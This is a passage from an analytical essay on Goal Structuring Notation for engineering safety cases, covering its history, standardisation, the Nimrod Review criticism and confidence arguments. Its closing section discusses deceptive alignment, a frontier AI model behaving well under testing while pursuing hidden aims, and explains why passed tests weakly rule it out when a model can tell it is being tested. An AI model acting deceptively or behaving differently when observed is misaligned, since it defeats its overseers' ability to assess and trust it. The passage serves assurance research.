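The path also misses a possible effect on the secondary system's integrity level. That system now has to step in 7.5 times as often as predicted. If the engineers chose integrity level 2 because they expected it to act rarely, they need to revisit that choice, but no arrow leads from the fault tree to the claims about integrity levels. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that a goal structure records only some of the dependencies in a safety case and that engineers need other models for the rest.

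**Change step 4 is to decide how to repair the argument.** Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the engineers can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. Weakening G5 would breach the limit for catastrophic hazards. Restricting the context might work if all three failures happened in hot weather and the operators could shut the system down above a certain temperature. More evidence could come from testing the secondary system. If it fails only once in 10,000 demands, the probability of H2 drops to 3 × 10⁻⁷, but demonstrating that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

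The engineers could also change the design. For example, they might trace the failures to one type of sensor and replace it. If their new estimate for the primary system is 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per year, the probability of H2 is then 5 × 10⁻⁷. They cannot tell from the diagram which repair is best, since that depends on cost, availability and how far they trust the new estimate.

Step 2 is then repeated to check the repair. The new sensor may invalidate the proof that H1 cannot occur, if that proof relied on the old sensor's behaviour. The sensor may need new software, which would make the development records for the primary system out of date. It may also introduce a hazard that is not on the list.

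In step 5 of the change process, the engineers recover the argument, starting from the highest damaged claim and working down. G1, G2 and G5 can keep their wording, but the solution must now refer to the revised fault tree and the data it is based on.

### Arguments that withstand change

Kelly and McDermid also looked for ways to write arguments that need less repair. In one of their examples, a reactor's shutdown system has to respond within 5 seconds. Code analysis gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest time in testing is 2.4 seconds. The engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. They could accept a weaker argument for now, because the tests still support the claim by a wide margin, but Kelly and McDermid think it is probably best to fix the tool and rerun the analysis. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would reword one goal and the top claim would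 still hold.

This argument has a safety margin and two different kinds of evidence. Kelly and McDermid recommend both, and compare a margin to a car's crumple zone. But they treat the tests as enough on their own, which the argument's author would have to state in words under SCSC's later rules.

Kelly and McDermid added the process to version 4 of the Safety Argument Manager, York's software for safety cases. The software follows the links and prompts the engineer to consider each possible effect. In their experience, such support is vital for anything beyond trivial examples.

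### Staged safety cases

It is cheaper to find a hole in a safety argument before building the system. Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, presented to automotive engineers in Detroit in March 2004, criticises the older habit of leaving the safety case until the design and analysis were complete. The people writing it then had to defend whatever design they received, and often fell back on probabilities where a design feature would have been more convincing. By then, people had also forgotten some of the reasons behind the design.

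Kelly's main example is the Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield, a nuclear site in the north of England. The designers developed a firm proposal with little reference to the safety case, then passed it to the safety department, which found hazards that made a convincing case impossible. They produced an expensive redesign in the same way, and the safety department found other serious problems. The designers didn't treat the safety case as part of the design requirements until the third redesign, which was acceptable. The example shows how expensive a late safety case can be, though it is a single case and the last team also had two failed attempts to learn from. Kelly notes that few companies are willing to publicise such failures.

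The British defence standard for safety-critical software, 00-55, required three versions of the safety case:

- The preliminary safety case follows the definition and review of the system's requirements. It gives the main hazards, the outline of the argument and the evidence that the engineers expect to collect.
- The interim safety case follows the initial design and early validation, and the engineers update the argument to match what they now know about the design.
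- The operational safety case comes just before the system enters service, with complete evidence about the system as built.

GSN suits the preliminary version because an author can draw claims before there is any evidence for them. Kelly's example is a new car braking system. The outline contains claims that the engineers have dealt with the hazards, that the system complies with the relevant laws and standards, and that it is safer than existing brakes. The author has not yet decided which existing brakes to use for comparison, so a context box marks them as still to be defined. The customer or regulator can object to the approach while it is still cheap to change.

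### Modular safety cases

Several teams or companies may write parts of the safety case for a large system. Kelly extended GSN to cope with this in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Cases* (2001), which SCSC lists as a research report commissioned by QinetiQ, a British defence company. Each part of the safety case is a module, and its interface lists the objectives the module meets, the evidence and context it contains, and what it needs from other modules. When one module supports a claim in another, the teams record the agreement as a contract. They can then change the inside of a module without reopening the whole case, as long as the module still meets its contracts. This is particularly useful for integrated modular avionics, where airlines and air forces want to rearrange functions on a shared computer without writing a new safety case each time. Each team may assume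 that another has dealt with a hazard, or nobody may examine how the parts interact, so Kelly wants at least one module to cover the interactions.

### Kelly and Weaver's 2004 paper

Kelly and Rob Weaver, another York researcher, presented GSN to a broader research audience in *The Goal Structuring Notation – A Safety Argument Notation* (2004). They wrote it for a workshop on assurance cases at the International Conference on Dependable Systems and Networks in Florence that summer. Howell, Guerra and colleagues (2004) give the workshop's subtitle in *Workshop on Assurance Cases* as "Best Practices, Possible Obstacles, and Future Opportunities". Many in this audience probably knew the general idea of structured assurance cases. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra observe in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that most regulations for critical systems already required a documented case, and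 that authors increasingly built it from claims, arguments and evidence.

Kelly and Weaver introduce GSN as a graphical notation for the elements of a safety argument and, "perhaps more significantly", the relationships between them. NASA's *Goal Structuring Notation Arguments*, a help page for the agency's CertWare software, later quoted this sentence to explain the notation. Kelly had used the same sentence in Detroit. The emphasis on relationships fits York's other work of the period, because engineers need explicit links to reuse an argument, trace a change through it or divide it into modules.

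But the links do not show how strong the support is, a problem Weaver was studying. In *Software Safety Arguments* (2002), Weaver, McDermid and Kelly pointed out that most software standards prescribe processes for each integrity level, and that developers justify their software mainly by appealing to the standard. They wanted a systematic way to categorise the evidence itself. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Reasoning about the Assurance of Safety Arguments* (2004), Weaver, Fenn and Kelly considered the assurance of the argument, meaning how much confidence it justifies. In the control-system example, a reviewer would ask how much confidence the proof gives in the claim about H1, and how much the audits of tools and tests give in the claims about software. Weaver and colleagues tried the idea on an industrial aerospace case, which can show that the approach is practical but not that its judgements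 of confidence are correct.

### Early applications and reported benefits

By 2004 companies were using GSN on some large projects. Kelly's Detroit paper lists nine applications:

- avionics for the Eurofighter
- the Hawk aircraft
- Ministry of Defence sites
- submarine propulsion
- British military air traffic management
- Swedish air traffic control
- new signalling on the Dorset coast railway
- the extension of London Underground's Jubilee line
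- control systems for Rolls-Royce's Trent engines

Kelly reports that the main benefit for these companies was that developers, safety engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities understood the safety argument better. He says this improved their discussions and helped them agree on an approach sooner. Kelly was GSN's leading advocate, and he relays adopters' experiences without measurements or a comparison with projects that used prose. The list is therefore good evidence that industry found GSN usable, but much weaker evidence that it made safety cases better.

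Readers also had to learn the notation first. The February 2004 safety case for the Tornado combat aircraft used GSN in two annexes and explained the symbols in another, *Annex A to Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), headed "Goal Structured Notation".

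## Standardisation, criticism and use from 2005 to 2026

By the mid-2000s engineers in many companies were drawing goal structures, but they had never agreed on a definition of the notation. Kelly's thesis had fixed the core symbols, and York's later papers had added more for patterns and modules. In 2007 users from industry and universities set out to write a standard. By then critics, including Kelly, were warning that a diagram could make a weak safety case look convincing.

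### The community standard

GSN's users did not reach a consensus until 2011. Origin Consulting (York) published it that November as the *GSN Community Standard Version 1*. The contributors included BAE Systems, Thales, the Ministry of Defence, the University of York and Adelard, which sells software for drawing safety cases.

Work on a second version started soon afterwards, but the review group stalled in 2014. In 2017 it merged into the Safety-Critical Systems Club's new Assurance Case Working Group. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) contained the clarifications and minor corrections that the members had already agreed. They kept the harder subjects, such as modular arguments, for *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

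Version 3 is a much bigger revision. Authors can now attach a separate argument about confidence to any link, draw objections in the diagram itself, and use a "template" for arguments that repeat. The slides that introduced the revision, SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), illustrate the template with an aircraft's fuel control software, which could contribute to fuel starvation in three ways and to fuel exhaustion in two. The author draws the argument once and lists the five contributions in a table, instead of drawing five nearly identical branches.

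Version 3 still appears to be the latest. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) turned GSN into a vocabulary that software can process, and the January 2026 revision of that vocabulary still uses Version 3. The Safety Critical Systems Club's page, *Assurance Cases Working Group (ACWG)*, mentions no successor. Some problems that the working group left for the next version therefore appear to remain unresolved. It had not clearly explained how the new extensions work together, and it had defined "rebuttal" and "undercutting" differently in two places.

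### Adoption by 2013

The best-known figures for GSN's spread come from the University of York, which compiled them in 2013 for a national assessment of research:

- Adelard had licensed its safety case software to 3,000 users, most of whom used it for GSN.
- Adelard reported that 75% of all UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case.
- The GSN user club, which York staff founded in 2006, had met 18 times and attracted 117 people from 52 companies.
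- Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, required GSN arguments in safety case reports.

York also listed newer users in offshore oil, space, medical devices and cars, and said that GSN's uses ranged from the Battle of Britain Memorial Flight to the driverless pods at Heathrow's Terminal 5.

York was arguing that its own research had an impact, and Adelard was selling the software, so both had reasons to present the figures favourably. I would trust the figures as a sign that GSN was common in British defence, but they don't measure the quality of the safety cases. York gives no data for its further claim that GSN leads to safer systems.

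### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) explains that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, led the independent inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* recounts his conclusion that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft. The actual safety case missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

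Haddon-Cave called GSN "a useful structured way of presenting a complex safety argument", but he also criticised how it was used. He said that consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced "outsized" GSN charts in back offices and charged large sums for them. Some charts were yards long and covered a wall, and GSN seemed to have become an end in itself. York quoted his praise in its 2013 submission and left out the criticisms. The nuclear regulator, ONR, reproduces them in its guidance to inspectors.

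His more serious objection was that engineers write safety cases to argue that a system is safe, when they should examine why it might not be. He called the resulting cases self-fulfilling prophecies. Kelly's method is open to this objection because it starts with a top goal such as "Control System is Safe", and every later step is a search for support. An engineer who works this way can easily overlook evidence that the system is unsafe.

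Most of Haddon-Cave's other complaints would apply equally to safety cases written in prose. He said safety cases were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and ignored the ageing of old aircraft. A better notation would not have made the Nimrod's own safety case easier to access or better known. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, and operators at the aircraft's base did not know it existed.

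Kelly had already made some of the same points. In *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases*, Habli and Kelly (2007) argued that the integrity of a safety case depends mainly on the quality of its reasoning and the trustworthiness of its evidence, which a goal structure only depicts. They compared the goal structure to Magritte's painting of a pipe, whose caption says it is not a pipe. So a regulator who approves a diagram without examining the fault trees behind it has not reviewed the safety case.

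In a January 2008 article, Kelly listed seven traps, which Haddon-Cave repeated and recommended as compulsory reading. One was the "illusion of pictures", in which colourful, hyperlinked diagrams make people overconfident. Another was a goal structure that claims "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and simply points to the hazard log, when the real argument is less straightforward. That wording closely resembles goal G2 in Kelly and McDermid's own control-system example, though their version goes on to argue about each hazard.

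ONR found similar habits in nuclear safety cases, including a "good news culture" and expert judgements that usually favoured the existing design. Its guidance gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common these problems were. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". A new name might change how people approach the work, but they could still start from a conclusion.

### Arguments about confidence

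*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), proposed writing two linked arguments to show how far a reader should trust the support that GSN's arrows represent. The safety argument would contain only claims about the system and its parts, and everything in it would have to bear directly on a hazard. The confidence argument would explain why the reader should believe the safety argument. Hawkins and his colleagues thought that people who mixed the two included anything that might be relevant to safety, which made weak points hard to find.

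Their rule would change the control-system example considerably. Goals G3, G7 and G8 are claims about how engineers developed the software, so they would move to the confidence argument. The remaining argument would need direct claims about how the software behaves, and the original example has few of these.

A small black square marks the connection between the two arguments. It is called an "argument claim point" in Version 3's change history and an "assurance claim point" in its rules. Each square has an identifier that leads to a confidence argument.

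| Position of the square | What the confidence argument has to show | Possible use in the control-system example |
|---|---|---|
| Link from a goal to its sub-goals | The sub-goals are enough to support the goal | Dealing with H1, H2 and H3 is enough for G2 |
| Link to context | The context is appropriate here | The hazard list fits this system and its surroundings |
| Link from a goal to a solution | The evidence is good enough for the claim | The fault tree supports the probability given for H2 |

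Version 3 also allows a square on a solution or context element itself when the question is whether the document is trustworthy rather than whether it is relevant.

Hawkins and colleagues require a confidence argument to give grounds for believing an assertion, identify gaps in what the engineers know ("assurance deficits"), and show that the remaining gaps are too small to cause concern. For example, a safety argument may claim that a program always returns a value even though nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. The author should then consider how likely that analysis would be to find one.

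The same method works for the fault tree behind H2. The tree's original figure of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year assumes that the two protection systems fail independently. Suppose nobody has checked whether overheating could disable both. Write c for the yearly probability of such a shared failure. The total is roughly:

4 × 10⁻⁷ + c

G5 requires this to be below 10⁻⁶, so c must be below 6 × 10⁻⁷. If overheating disabled both systems once in 100,000 years, c would be 10⁻⁵ and H2 would be about ten times the limit. The claim is very sensitive to this gap, so the engineers need evidence before they can dismiss it.

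The example in Version 3 of the standard is an insulin pump. One gap in the argument is that a patient might alter the pump, so the design document would no longer describe it. The reply is that these patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported any tampering, and that the pump's internal checks would very probably reveal it. The checks are the most convincing of these reasons, because patients who tamper with a pump may not report it.

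The method can produce a lot of documentation. The top of the insulin pump argument has six elements and nine claim points, each of which needs its own confidence argument. One of these is about whether faults in a commercial word processor could have corrupted the design document. Unless an author is selective, the confidence arguments will recreate the bulk that Hawkins and colleagues wanted to remove. The squares also do not show how strong the support is. Hawkins and colleagues kept to qualitative arguments and left quantification to people who see a use for it.

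### Counter-arguments in the diagram

Version 3's "dialectic" extension lets people record objections to an argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group linked it to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias. A dashed arrow called Challenges can run from a goal or solution to any element or link in dispute. A cross over an element or link marks it as defeated.

The maintenance records, for example, showed three failures of the primary protection system where the fault tree predicted 0.4. An engineer adds the records as a solution, draws a dashed arrow from them to G5, and puts a cross on G5. A colleague then finds that two of the three were planned shutdowns that someone had logged as failures by mistake. The colleague's report challenges the records, so the cross moves from G5 to the records. A single real failure would not be surprising, since the predicted rate gives a 33% chance of at least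 one.

The engineer has to choose carefully which part of the argument to challenge. A fault tree may be correct for the system as designed but irrelevant to a modified version. The challenge then belongs on the link between the fault tree and the claim, because the evidence itself is sound. If a goal has several sub-goals, the engineer cannot challenge just one of the links, because the inference depends on all of them together. The engineer has to insert a strategy and challenge that instead.

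The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group leaves it to expert judgement how far a defeat spreads through the rest of the diagram. In one of its examples, G1 has three sub-goals and a challenge defeats G4, but the experts decide that G1 is still valid, only with weaker support. This sits awkwardly with GSN's basic rule, under which the author originally asserted:

(G2 ∧ G3 ∧ G4) → G1

Once G4 has gone, anyone who still accepts G1 is relying on a different inference:

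(G2 ∧ G3) → G1

That may well be reasonable, but it is a stronger claim than the original because it draws the same conclusion from less support. The author should redraw the argument and defend the new step. The working group does say that authors will more often revise the structure at this point, and advises them to record their reasons.

What an unanswered challenge means is also somewhat unclear. In the working group's illustration, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it. But the group also allows a process in which a challenge only raises a doubt for later discussion, so readers need to know which process a project used.

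The extension is probably the notation's most direct reply to Haddon-Cave, because it gives objections a place in the safety case, but someone still has to raise them. Kelly listed a shortage of people with the skill to challenge an argument as one of his seven traps, and an author who wants approval may add only the challenges that are easy to defeat.

### Other readers and formal logic

Some readers find diagrams hard to read. The same claims can be written as an indented outline, a table or structured prose, none of which needs special symbols. Outlines work well when each claim supports only one other. A diagram is better when one piece of evidence supports several claims, because the reader can see all the links at once.

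The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* leaves the choice of approach open, advising that alternatives to GSN are not necessarily inferior. The ministry thinks GSN makes the reasoning easier to check, but warns that poor use can give "an unrealistic impression of rigour". It also points out that omissions are harder to find than faults in what the author has written.

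Some researchers have tried to make these arguments more rigorous by translating them into formal logic. GSN's own semantics remain largely informal. In logic, the claim that the engineers have dealt with every identified hazard becomes:

∀h (Identified(h) → Mitigated(h))

In words, for every h, if h is an identified hazard, then the engineers have mitigated it. This does not follow from Mitigated(H1), Mitigated(H2) and Mitigated(H3) alone. It needs another premise, that H1, H2 and H3 are the only identified hazards:

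∀h (Identified(h) → (h = H1 ∨ h = H2 ∨ h = H3))

If a safety argument were written in formal logic, a program could detect a missing premise that a human reviewer might supply without noticing. But no program can determine from the formula whether the engineers identified every hazard that matters. Formal logic also makes the argument harder to read for many of the people who need it, including operators, maintenance staff and some regulators. It seems most useful for the deductive parts of an argument, such as a proof about software, and least useful for judgements about evidence.

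### Whether GSN works

Adoption figures and users' reports cannot settle whether GSN works better than prose, but a controlled test of review would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could write one safety argument with ten planted flaws and give it to some reviewers as prose and to others as a goal structure. Both groups would need the same evidence, time and experience, and the GSN group would need training in the notation. The researchers would then count the real flaws and false alarms each group reported. If some flaws were missing hazards, the test would also show whether a neat diagram makes omissions harder to notice. It would not show whether GSN makes systems safer, which is much harder to measure because serious accidents are rare and many other things affect them.

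Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021), in *Safety Cases*, argue that the lack of evidence from practice is a problem for safety case methods in general. Proponents have instead relied on theories such as Toulmin's and on plausible, common-sense arguments. The criticism is more credible because Habli and Hawkins both contributed to the GSN standard.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out a method that changes how engineers work rather than the notation they use. Engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe and use what they find to change its design and operation. They keep using the safety case to make decisions while the system is in service. This answers Haddon-Cave's criticism more fully than the dialectic extension can, because the search for problems starts before anyone has a finished argument to defend. Hawkins illustrates the method with an infusion pump,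 a device that delivers drugs to a patient, but a worked example cannot establish that other teams would produce better safety cases with the method.

### GSN in work on AI

In March 2026 researchers published part of a GSN safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. One hazard it covered was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing because doing so serves aims its developers do not want it to have.

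Because of this hazard, confidence in evidence needs its own argument. Suppose a goal says that a model is not deceptive, and the solution is a set of tests that it passed. If a well-behaved model would pass 99% of the time and a deceptive one 98%, a pass should move someone who was 90% sure that the model was not deceptive to only about 90.1%. At the claim point between the tests and the goal, the author would have to explain why a deceptive model would probably have failed, for example because it could not tell that it was in a test. Without such an explanation, the developers need a different kind of evidence, because more of the same tests will not help much.

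Researchers have also tried using AI to review safety cases, and a November 2025 study examined language models as reviewers of GSN cases. Software is well suited to parts of the job, such as finding a goal that makes two claims or a strategy that leads straight to a solution. To judge whether the evidence is good enough, a model would also need the analyses and test reports that the diagram refers to, and enough information about the system to identify what is missing from them.
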